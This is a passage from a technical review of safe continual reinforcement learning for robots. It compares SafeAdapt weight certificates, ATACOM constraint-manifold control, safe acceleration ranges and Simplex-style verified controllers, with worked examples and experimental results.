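| 9 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Clipping is safe for every new task, but no fixed EWC strength is, because a distant enough optimum can outweigh the penalty. Clipping also lets the weight move freely inside the interval, so here it gets closer to the new optimum than EWC does, whether the EWC strength is safe for both tasks or only for the nearer one.

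Clipping can be needlessly strict in the other direction. If a new task had its optimum at 6, that weight would be safe, but clipping would stop the weight at 3.9 because the box is symmetric around the old weight.

### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues trained a policy on one layout of each grid world and adapted it to another. In Frozen Lake the holes move, and the network's input includes a task label. In Poisoned Apple the agent collects good apples and must avoid poisoned ones. The network receives no task label, only the grid with the agent and the apples. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

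| Environment | Method | Critical states handled safely, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 by 4 | Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 by 5 | Plain fine-tuning | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
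| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

All three methods solve the new Frozen Lake task, but only SafeAdapt's policies still take safe actions in every critical state of the old one. After plain fine-tuning, the policies take safe actions in 88% of critical states, yet nine out of ten lead the agent into a hole, because one wrong move on the route is enough.

In Poisoned Apple, plain fine-tuning and EWC leave some critical states unsafe, but every method still produces only safe runs because the agents do not pass through those states. Testing the agents only on the task would miss this fault, which could cause harm if a later update changed their route.

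SafeAdapt preserves safety better than it preserves performance on the old task. In Poisoned Apple, the original policy scored 1.96 on the old task. After adaptation with SafeAdapt it scored 0.91, no higher than after plain fine-tuning. In Frozen Lake, one of the ten adapted agents no longer reaches the old goal, though it still avoids the holes.

The comparison with EWC uses a single penalty strength, 5,000. A stronger penalty might have protected more states but reduced performance on the new task.

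The researchers also tested larger lakes, using a different layout and the same network size throughout. On grids of 4 by 4, 6 by 6 and 8 by 8, plain fine-tuning handled about half of the old critical states safely. EWC handled 67%, 74% and 79% safely, and SafeAdapt handled all of them safely. On the largest grid, SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task fell to 0.88, while the other two methods solved it every time. The paper reports ten seeds for this test too, but 0.88 fits seven successes in eight runs better than any result out of ten, so two runs may be missing.

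### Where the guarantee stops

An 8-by-8 grid has 64 cells, so a program can check all of them. A robot arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint would have 100 trillion states, before counting its speeds. Checking only a sample would leave the other states without a guarantee. Interval bounds could in principle cover a small range of states at once, as they do for images, but varying the inputs and the weights together would make the bounds looser.

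The guarantee also depends on the agent acting greedily. During PPO training, the agent samples its actions to explore, so in a state where the safe actions have a total probability of 0.76, it would choose an unsafe action 24% of the time.

The certificate covers only the old task. While an agent learns to cross a new lake, SafeAdapt's clipping does not prevent it from falling into the new holes. The certificate would also be out of date if the old task changed, for example if a hole opened in a different place.

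The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task, and the largest box may not be the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the best boxes for the next task appeared early in the search, before the box reached its full size. Later, the box grew along weights that hardly mattered, while the weights that the next task needed stayed nearly fixed.

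Choosing which weights to leave free improved accuracy considerably. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% with the ordinary box. Fixing the 5% of weights most important for the first task raised it to 39%. With a few examples from the second task in advance, the researchers could instead widen the box for the weights that task needed, which raised accuracy to 73%. A robot's operator would have to know something about the robot's next task to use this last option.

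Equality constraints do not suit this method. In the two-weight network whose output must lie on a circle, any box of positive width around (1, 0) contains points off the circle. The only certifiable box would be the single point (1, 0), so the network could learn nothing new.

### Boxes for many tasks

SafeAdapt's experiments involve one old task and one new one. For a longer sequence, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep the weights in the intersection of all the boxes, so the guarantee for every earlier task still holds. As tasks are added, this intersection can only stay the same or shrink.

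Suppose the first task allows a weight to range from 0.1 to 3.9, and training on the second task moves it to 0.5. If the second task is safe only when the weight is below 1, the new interval might run from 0.1 to 0.9. The third task would then have an interval of width 0.8 to train in, down from 3.8 for the second. If each new task removed a tenth of every interval's width, 12% of the original width would remain after twenty tasks.

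If two tasks are trained separately and one requires a weight to be positive while the other requires it to be negative, their boxes do not overlap. Training inside the earlier box avoids this, because the new weights then lie in both boxes. But the best policy inside the earlier box may not be safe enough for the new task. In that case, no box can be certified around it, and the sequence must either stop or continue without a guarantee for that task.

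Some evidence suggests that the room for weight updates need not run out quickly. Wołczyk and colleagues trained a classifier on twenty tasks in a row, and it could still learn at the end. However, they guaranteed only a share of its accuracy, which restricted the weights less than a rule for every critical state would.

*HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypernetwork to generate the intervals and searches for one set of weights that suits all tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that later updates to the hypernetwork's own weights have no hard limits, so the guarantee is not strict.

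A more promising remedy is to recompute the box around the current weights and check it against all the old tasks at once. The new box may then extend beyond the old one in safe directions. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this with stored examples, and with a large store their method beat an established replay method on the hardest version of the digit test. SafeAdapt might not need to store any experience, because a program can regenerate the list of critical states whenever the box needs to move, as long as the engineer keeps the safety rule and a description of each old task's states.

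## Robot air hockey: allowing only movements that respect the limits

A robot arm that plays air hockey must keep its mallet at the height of the table, which is an equality constraint, and inside the table's edges, which is an inequality constraint. SafeAdapt's boxes of weights cannot handle the equality, and no program could list every dangerous state of a fast arm. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt leaves the weights unconstrained and instead uses a fixed calculation to turn any output of the policy network into a movement that respects the limits.

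Liu, Tateo and colleagues introduced this method, called ATACOM, in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2021) and tested it in simulation. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues extended the theory in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) and used the method to train a real robot arm.

### Writing the limits as equations

An engineer first writes each limit as a function $k(s)$ of the robot's state $s$ that is zero or negative while the limit holds. For a table edge at $x = 1$ m, this could be $k = x - 1$. The engineer then adds a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, which measures the room that is left, and turns the inequality into an equation:

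$$c(s, \mu) = k(s) + \mu = 0$$

With the mallet at 0.7 m, the slack is 0.3. An equality constraint is already an equation and needs no slack. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy all the equations form a surface, the constraint manifold, and the robot respects its limits as long as it stays on this surface.

To find movements that stay on the surface, the calculation needs a model of the robot. ATACOM assumes

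$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f(s) + G(s)\,u_s, \qquad \frac{d\mu_i}{dt} = \alpha(\mu_i)\, u_{\mu,i}$$

Here $f$ is the drift, which is how the state changes without any command, and $G$ describes the effect of the command $u_s$. The slack has its own command, $u_\mu$, which exists only in the calculation. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the slack is zero, so the slack cannot become negative.

The Jacobian $J_k$ lists how fast each constraint function changes with each coordinate of the state. By the chain rule,

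$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \psi + J_u \begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \psi = J_k f, \qquad J_u = \begin{bmatrix} J_k G & A \end{bmatrix}$$

where $A$ is a diagonal matrix of the values $\alpha(\mu_i)$. Any error in $c$ should shrink, so the calculation sets $dc/dt = -\lambda c$ for some positive $\lambda$ and solves for the command:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^\dagger\, \psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^\dagger\, c \;+\; B_u\, u$$

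The pseudoinverse $J_u^\dagger$ gives the smallest command with the required effect. The first term cancels the drift, and the second corrects any error. The columns of $B_u$ are the directions tangent to the surface, along which $c$ does not change, so $J_u B_u = 0$. The policy supplies only $u$, which determines how these directions are combined.

Substituting the command back gives $dc/dt = \psi - \psi - \lambda c + 0 = -\lambda c$. This doesn't depend on the policy's output $u$, so no choice of $u$ can push the robot off the surface.

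### Steps around a circle

Suppose a point must stay on the unit circle and the policy commands its velocity. The constraint is $c = x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 0$, with Jacobian $(2x, 2y)$. At (1, 0) the Jacobian is (2, 0), so the tangent direction is (0, 1). There is no drift, and the policy chooses only the speed and direction of movement along the tangent.

A digital controller holds each command for a short time, while the tangent direction changes continuously. A tangent step of 0.1 from (1, 0) therefore ends at (1, 0.1), which is $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$ from the centre. Each further step adds 0.01 to the squared distance, so after 100 steps the point is 1.414 from the centre.

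The correction term prevents this build-up. At (1, 0.1), $c$ is 0.01 and $J^\dagger c$ is about (0.00495, 0.0005). Subtracting the full correction moves the point to about (0.995, 0.0995), which has length 1.00001. The next tangent step adds a new error, but the length stays near 1.005 instead of growing. With steps of 0.01, it stays near 1.00005. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the method's developers, likewise describes the violations as arbitrarily small but not zero.

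The drift term matters when the policy commands accelerations. A point moving around a circle of radius 1 m at 0.5 m/s needs an inward acceleration of 0.25 m/s² to stay on the circle. The drift term supplies this acceleration, so the policy does not have to learn it.

### Slowing down near a limit

For an inequality, the tangent direction changes with the room that is left. Take a mallet that moves straight towards an edge at distance $\mu$. The tangent direction is proportional to $(\alpha, -1)$, so the mallet moves at $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ times the speed that the policy requests. Liu and colleagues recommend $\alpha(\mu) = e^{\beta\mu} - 1$, which gives these speeds:

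| Distance to the edge | Share of requested speed, $\beta = 3$ | Share of requested speed, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1 m | 33% | 86% |
| 0.01 m | 3% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A larger $\beta$ interferes less with the policy but requires a faster controller, because the permitted speed changes more abruptly near the edge.

The same scaling also slows movements away from the edge. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by ignoring any limit that the requested movement would not approach. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, robots learned faster with this change. Violations were generally similar or lower, except early in training.

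A limit on position needs one more change if the policy commands accelerations, because an acceleration cannot alter the position instantly. ATACOM then limits the mallet's speed towards the edge in proportion to the remaining distance. With a factor of 2 per second, a mallet 10 cm from the edge may approach it at no more than 20 cm/s.

The 2024 proof shows that a robot starting within its limits stays there, and that one starting slightly outside them returns. It assumes that the constraint functions are smooth and the model is accurate. The robot must also have at least as many independent controls as limits it touches at once, and its motors must be able to carry out the command.

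If a disturbance is bounded, so is the constraint violation it causes. For example, if something can push the arm towards a wall at up to 5 cm/s and $\lambda$ is 10 per second, the arm can settle at most 5 mm too close to the wall.

### Simulated air hockey

In 2021, Liu and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm to hit a puck while keeping its mallet on the table surface. They switched off collisions between the arm and the table, so only the constraint could hold the mallet at the right height. The arm learned to hit the puck when the simulator applied the correction at least every 0.004 seconds. At intervals of 0.02 seconds, the corrections dominated the movement and the arm learned poorly.

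The 2024 simulation imposed 21 limits, 14 on joint angles and the other seven on the positions of the mallet, wrist and elbow. With an accurate model, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of its training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the control rate of 50 commands per second and to errors in following the commands.

### Learning on the real table

A policy's scoring rate fell from 87% of shots in simulation to 12% on the real table, where the puck and the arm moved slightly differently. Liu and colleagues then let the arm continue learning there for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each attempt. The results table compares the arm's results with those of a conventional motion planner.

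| Controller on the real table | Shots that scored | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Motion planner | 30% | 1.23 m/s |
| Policy from simulation | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Same policy after 3,000 episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

After the first 500 episodes, the arm played worse than before. Its estimates of future reward came from the simulator and led to bad updates until it had enough real data. Yet the largest constraint violation in the test shots stayed close to zero throughout.

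The violation figure covers only the 100 test shots taken after every 500 training episodes. At the simulator's rate of 0.1%, the 3,000 training episodes would include about three violations.

Conventional robotics also has better methods than this planner. According to *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024), model predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model to plan a short way ahead, beat all the other approaches in the competition, including on the real robot.

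### Accelerations that leave room to brake

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, developed a simpler method for limits on single joints. At each decision, it calculates the lowest and highest acceleration that are safe for each joint. The network outputs a number $m$ between −1 and 1, and the joint receives

$$a = a_{\min} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min})$$

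Every output therefore corresponds to a safe acceleration.

Checking only the next interval would not make this range safe. Suppose a joint is turning toward its limit at 60 degrees per second, is 18 degrees away, and can brake at up to 120 degrees per second squared. If the network decides every 0.1 seconds, the joint could keep its speed for one interval and still be 12 degrees from the limit. But it would then need 15 degrees to stop, so it would overshoot the limit by 3 degrees even at full braking.

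The safe range must therefore leave enough room to stop later. Assuming constant acceleration during the interval, the highest safe value $a$ satisfies

$$\underbrace{6 + 0.005\,a}_{\text{travel in the interval}} + \underbrace{\frac{(60 + 0.1\,a)^2}{2 \times 120}}_{\text{braking distance}} = 18$$

which gives about −57. The joint must brake at between 57 and 120 degrees per second squared, and an output of 0 selects the middle of this range, about 88. Kiemel and Kröger's full calculation also limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It allows for the fact that the network can change course only at fixed times, and ensures that at least one safe choice remains at every later decision.

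Tests of the method used a simulated arm that earned reward for moving all its joints as fast as possible, which pushes them towards their limits. One alternative gradually reduced the reward as a joint neared its limits, and another set the reward to zero after a violation. Each result comes from 1,000 episodes with a trained network.

| Decisions per second | Method | Episodes with a violation | Average speed |
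|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Safe range | 0.0% | 0.91 |
| | Gradual penalty | 8.0% | 0.51 |
| | Zero reward | 52.7% | 0.71 |
| 20 | Safe range | 0.0% | 0.88 |
| | Gradual penalty | 1.2% | 0.44 |
| | Zero reward | 41.5% | 0.58 |

The safe range also made the arm faster, close to the best possible average of 0.92, because the network did not have to learn to avoid the limits. Kiemel and Kröger moved another policy, trained to balance a ball on a plate, from simulation to a real arm. The method treats each joint separately, so it does not prevent collisions or excessive torques, which they address in later work.

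### What policy updates can and cannot change

Both calculations enforce the limits by construction, as the exponential map does for orientations, so retraining the policy cannot break them. When Kiemel and Kröger replaced the network's outputs with random numbers, the joint still stayed within its limits. The guarantees depend on correctly stated limits and an accurate model of the robot. Neither calculation restricts the policy's weights, so the range of weights available for learning does not shrink with each task, as it can with SafeAdapt's boxes.

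Changing the limits between tasks can harm an old skill even if the weights stay the same. In the table of speeds above, with $\beta = 3$, a request for full speed 10 cm from the edge produces 33% of that speed. If the next task moves the edge to 1 cm from the same position, the same request produces 3%. When the robot returns to the old task, the engineer must restore the old limits as well as the old behaviour.

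### Limits that the robot learns

Some limits are hard to write down, such as keeping clear of another robot whose arm is moving unpredictably. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended ATACOM to learn such limits during training. A second network estimates the total future violation from each state,

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \max(k(s_t), 0)\right]$$

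and the robot may enter only states where a cautious version of this estimate is below a threshold.

This means that forgetting can also affect the constraint. As the robot becomes safer, it records fewer failures, and new experiences replace the old failures in its limited memory. The second network could then underestimate the danger of some states. To prevent this, Günster and colleagues keep failures in a separate store, a form of replay. The robot also has to enter unsafe states to learn where they are, which makes training on real hardware difficult.

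The changing constraint also interfered with learning the task, because the same output $u$ produced different movements at different times. Günster and colleagues solved this by estimating the value of the robot's actual movement instead of the value of $u$.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) bases collision constraints on networks trained to estimate the distance to nearby objects. With such a constraint, a mobile robot avoided a person in a shared workspace while holding a cup upright. Freezing the distance network while the policy learns would stop later training from changing the constraint, but any errors in the network's estimates would remain.

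### Changed robots and conflicting limits

The guarantee also weakens when the robot does not match its model. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving ATACOM the wrong top speed for the simulated arm. When the model overstated the speed by 10% to 50%, violations increased because the arm could not carry out the commands meant to keep it safe. A worn motor would have the same effect. Understating the speed generally reduced violations but made the shots slower and less successful, so an engineer can trade performance for a safety margin.

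Limits can also conflict. Suppose a robot on a rail touches two walls that are closing in at the same speed. One limit requires it to move left and the other right. The pseudoinverse gives the compromise with the smallest squared error, which is to stay still, so the robot breaks both limits.

Such conflicts occurred in a test where a simulated robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that circled as fast as the robot could move. Even when given the obstacles' exact velocities, the robot succeeded in only 90% of runs. Liu and colleagues attribute the collisions to moments when several limits applied and no safe movement existed. The robot succeeded in 64% of runs when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and in 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

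Avoiding such traps requires looking further ahead than ATACOM does. Robohub compares the problem to predators surrounding their prey. Each step the prey takes can be safe until no safe step is left. Kiemel and Kröger's method does look further ahead, but only for a joint's own motion.

### No test over a sequence of tasks

No published study appears to have trained a robot on several tasks in turn with either method and then measured both its constraint violations and how well it kept its old skills. The real air hockey arm learned only one task. In a related test, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies with three simulated robots and three obstacles, then used them with up to 21 of either (*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*). An ATACOM controller under the policies kept safety rates almost perfect, but the policies learned nothing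 new as their surroundings changed.

Air hockey would suit a full test of learning new tasks under fixed limits. In 2021, Liu and colleagues trained a simulated three-joint arm both to hit a puck and to stop one, under the same limits. They trained the two skills separately, so the results do not show how well the arm would still hit after learning to defend.

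## A verified controller that takes over from the learner

Unlike ATACOM, which adjusts every command a policy outputs, the Simplex architecture leaves commands unchanged while the machine is well within its limits and switches to a simpler controller when the machine nears them. Engineers first used Simplex to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers on machines already in operation (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (September 2024), Cao, Mao and colleagues applied it to a policy that keeps training on the real machine.

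Their system has three parts. The learner is a reinforcement learning policy already trained in a simulator. The verified controller uses a physical model of the machine and is designed only to keep the machine safe. A coordinator checks the machine's state at every step and selects which of the two is in control. As with ATACOM, the learner's weights can change freely.

### The safety region and the switching rule

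One of the test machines is a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart must stay within 0.9 m of the centre of its track, and the pole within 0.8 radians (46°) of upright. Cao and colleagues replace such limits with a single region inside them,

$$V(s) = s^\top P s \le 1$$

where $s$ lists the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. They calculate the matrix $P$ from a simplified physical model.

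With their $P$, a cart at rest 20 cm to the right of the centre, with its pole upright and still, has a $V$ of 0.54. If the pole leans 0.02 radians (about 1°) to the right, $V$ rises to 0.68, because the cart must move further out to catch it. If the pole leans the same amount to the left, $V$ falls to 0.41.

The verified controller takes over as soon as $V$ reaches a threshold $\varepsilon$ below 1, and stays in control for $\tau$ steps:

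$$a(k) = \begin{cases} a_{\text{verified}}(k) & \text{if } V(s(t)) \ge \varepsilon \text{ and } t \le k \le t+\tau \\ a_{\text{learner}}(k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the cart, $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 10 steps, or a third of a second. The gap between 0.6 and 1 gives the verified controller room to recover. An equality constraint, such as keeping a mallet at table height, leaves no such room, so this method does not suit it.

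### How a physical model gives the controller

At a takeover in state $s(t)$, the verified controller aims for a point closer to the centre, $\chi s(t)$, with $\chi = 0.25$ for the cart. Its command is proportional to the remaining distance $e = s - \chi s(t)$:

$$a_{\text{verified}} = \hat F e$$

The system updates its physical model to the current state, which gives a matrix $A$ for the machine's own motion and a matrix $B$ for the effect of a command. It then searches for $\hat F$ and a matrix $\hat P$ that satisfy

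$$(1+\omega)(A+B\hat F)^\top \hat P\,(A+B\hat F) \prec \left(\beta - \kappa\eta\left(1+\tfrac{1}{\omega}\right)\right)\hat P, \qquad P \prec \hat P \prec \eta P$$

$M \prec N$ means that $x^\top M x$ is smaller than $x^\top N x$ for every nonzero $x$. $\kappa$ bounds the model's error, $\eta$ bounds how far $\hat P$ can differ from $P$, and the engineer chooses $\omega > 0$. A solution guarantees that $e^\top \hat P e$, a squared distance from the goal, shrinks at every step to at most $\beta$ times its previous value. Cao and colleagues rewrite the conditions as linear matrix inequalities, which standard software solves in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds.

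The machine must also stay inside the safety region on its way to the goal. A further condition ensures this:

$$(1-\chi)^2\,\eta\,\varepsilon + \chi^2 \varepsilon \le 0.5$$

With the cart's settings, including $\eta = 1.1$, the left side is 0.41.

### One takeover, step by step

A simpler example is a cart with no pole, whose position $s$ must stay between −1 and 1, so $V = s^2$. Each command moves the cart by the commanded amount. The learner drives the cart to 0.8, where $V$ is 0.64, and the verified controller takes over. The controller's goal is the position 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is 0.6 away. With $\hat F = -0.2$, each command should remove a fifth of the remaining distance.

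With the paper's $\kappa$ of 0.02, the squared model error can reach 2% of the squared distance, so the error itself can reach 14% of the distance. In the worst case, each step therefore removes only about 6%.

| Steps after takeover | Position, exact model | $V$ | Position, worst model error | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
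| 10 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

In both cases the cart is well below the threshold when the learner regains control. If the learner repeats the mistake, the coordinator steps in again.

### What "lifetime safety" guarantees

Cao and colleagues use "lifetime safety" to mean that a machine starting in the safety region stays there at every later step, whatever the stage of the learner's training and even if the training never succeeds. The guarantee covers only the limits that define the region, so the machine may still fail to complete its task.

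It also depends on several assumptions. The proof assumes that $V$ is at most $\varepsilon$ at the takeover, but the rule acts once $V$ has reached or passed $\varepsilon$. With the cart's settings, the argument still works for $V$ up to 0.73, so the learner must not be able to push $V$ from below 0.6 to above 0.73 in a single step.

The verified controller must also respond immediately. It runs in parallel with the learner so that a command is ready when the coordinator needs one, but the theorem does not account for slow sensors or motors. Its conditions also do not limit the force that the verified controller may command, so a motor might be too weak to deliver it.

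The assumption about model error limits how much the error changes from one state to another, but the proof also requires the error to be zero at the goal. A constant push satisfies the assumption because it is the same in every state, yet it can still make the controller fail. In the cart example, with the verified controller running and the model otherwise exact, a push of 0.2 per step moves the cart from 0.8 to 0.88, 0.94, 0.995 and then 1.04, which is outside the safety region.

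### Learning from the takeovers

The learner's command is the sum of a fixed part, which comes from the simplified physical model, and a part that the neural network learns. During a takeover, the system records what the network should have added to the fixed part to produce the verified controller's command:

$$a_{\text{network}} \leftarrow a_{\text{verified}} - a_{\text{fixed}}$$

If the verified controller applies −12 newtons and the fixed part would have been −9, the system stores −3 as the network's action. The network later trains on this corrected example along with its own experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises, for guards in general, that the network that estimates future reward should learn from the action the machine actually carried out.

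The reward also encourages safety because it is higher when $V$ falls. So the learner has an incentive to turn back before the verified controller takes over, unlike the running robots that earned reward only for speed.

### Tests on a cart and a four-legged robot

In the cart test, Cao and colleagues trained the learner in a simulator with varied friction, then changed the friction to a value outside that range. They compared the full system with the pre-trained policy and with a policy that kept learning without a guard. After two to five further episodes of learning, the full system kept the cart inside the safety region from every starting point they plotted, but under the other two, the cart left it. Across five random seeds, the guarded learner's reward also rose faster and more steadily.

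They then ran tests on a real Unitree A1, a dog-sized robot. The policy had trained in simulation at a target speed of 0.6 m/s, but the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s. Its body height had to stay within 12 cm of the 24 cm target, and its forward speed between 0 and 0.7 m/s. The full system kept the robot within these limits in its first 15-second episode. The pre-trained policy did not, and neither did a policy trained on the robot for 20 episodes without a guard.

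In the 20th episode, after only five minutes of training, the learner walked safely with the verified controller switched off. This shows fast learning, but the researchers did not return to the 0.6 m/s task, so the experiment does not measure forgetting.

### Later versions

The same group has extended the system several times. *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a cart-pole and two four-legged robots. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) added camera-based navigation, limits on the verified controller's commands, and a formula for how long a takeover must last to bring the robot back to a state from which the learner can resume.

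Cai and colleagues tested their version on a simulated robot crossing rough ground with trees and rocks. After 1,500 episodes, the robot still hit an obstacle. The safety region in this test covered forward speed and body height, so the collision did not contradict the guarantee. After 3,000 episodes, the robot reached its destination without colliding or falling.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) changed the assumption about model error to a limit on the size of the error itself, which allows for a steady push. It requires the robot to return only to a region around the goal. If the measured error exceeds the limit, the system adds a command to counteract it. This correction comes one step late, and the motors cannot counteract every kind of error.

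The settings that Mao and colleagues list for their cart-pole meet the theorem's conditions, but those for their two robot tests do not. On a scale where the safety limit is 1, the simulated robot's recovery region extends 0.3 from its centre, but the takeover point is 0.51 from that centre. The listed values may be misprints, but if they are correct, the theorem does not cover the takeovers in these tests.

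The robots still performed well. The real robot kept within its limits when people kicked it or dropped loads of about 4 pounds (1.8 kg) on its back. On simulated rough ground with patches of ice, two earlier Simplex-style systems, whose verified controllers use a fixed physical model, failed. One fell and the other hit an obstacle. Mao and colleagues' verified controller also failed on stony ground when they stopped updating its model.

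The solver took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on an Nvidia Jetson (a small computer common in robots), and 150 on a Raspberry Pi. The robot's control period is 33 milliseconds, so on the Raspberry Pi a new controller would arrive more than four steps late. The takeover threshold must leave room for such delays.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues focus on the computer that runs the two controllers, and divide a single chip into two isolated parts. The neural network runs under Linux in one part, while the monitor and the safe controller run in the other, under software with predictable timing. If the network crashes, responds late or comes under attack, the safe controller can still act.

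The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor switches to the safe controller before the pendulum leaves the region from which that controller can rebalance it. The second is a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Its surroundings are harder to describe with equations, so the monitor checks simpler limits, such as the rover's speed and distance from obstacles. In both cases, the safe controller prevented failures caused by the neural network.

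Nesti and colleagues also describe practical difficulties. Two controllers that are each stable can become unstable when they alternate, so the switching rule needs care. The fixed takeover time in Cao and colleagues' system helps because it prevents a switch at every step. Communication between the two parts of the chip adds delay, and each sensor or other device must belong to one part, which can slow the other. A monitor that allows for long delays must switch early, so the neural network is in control less often.

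### Can the guard hide forgetting?

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov and colleagues accept that a guard can keep a machine safe even after unrestricted training. They certify the weights instead, partly because a guard may hide the fact that the learner has forgotten how to behave safely.

One reply is that the machine stays safe whether or not the learner forgets, and an engineer can detect forgetting by counting takeovers. Mao and colleagues calculate the share of each episode in which the verified controller has control. In their cart-pole test, which began with an untrained learner, takeovers became rare after 50 episodes.

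But frequent takeovers reduce performance. On Mao and colleagues' rough ground, the verified controller alone took 55.5 seconds to finish the course, compared with 45.3 for the full system, and used 23% more energy. In Cai and colleagues' test, it took 31% longer. If the policy forgot so much that the verified controller was always active, the system would lose all of this advantage. The loss could be greater on a task that the verified controller cannot perform, because the controller would only keep returning the machine to the middle of its safety region.

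The takeover count also covers only the conditions that the machine currently meets. Suppose a robot learns to walk on ice, then spends a month on grass and forgets how to walk on ice. The count stays low until the robot walks on ice again. A robot that stands still because it has forgotten how to walk also needs no takeovers. A rise in takeovers may mean that the ground has changed, not that the policy has forgotten anything.

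The learner also learns about danger from takeovers, which become rarer as it improves. Mao and colleagues therefore keep takeovers in a separate store, as Günster and colleagues do with failures, and draw more training examples from it when $V$ is high. They tested this with a cart that spent only 10% of its training in unusual conditions. When the guard was off in those conditions, a learner trained with separate stores was considerably safer than one trained with a single store.

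The policy's own safety matters most when the guard fails or someone removes it, for example to run the policy on a cheaper robot whose computer is too slow for the solver. The group's tests with the guard off show that a policy can learn to act safely on its current task. None of these tests checks whether the policy still acts safely on that task after being trained on another.
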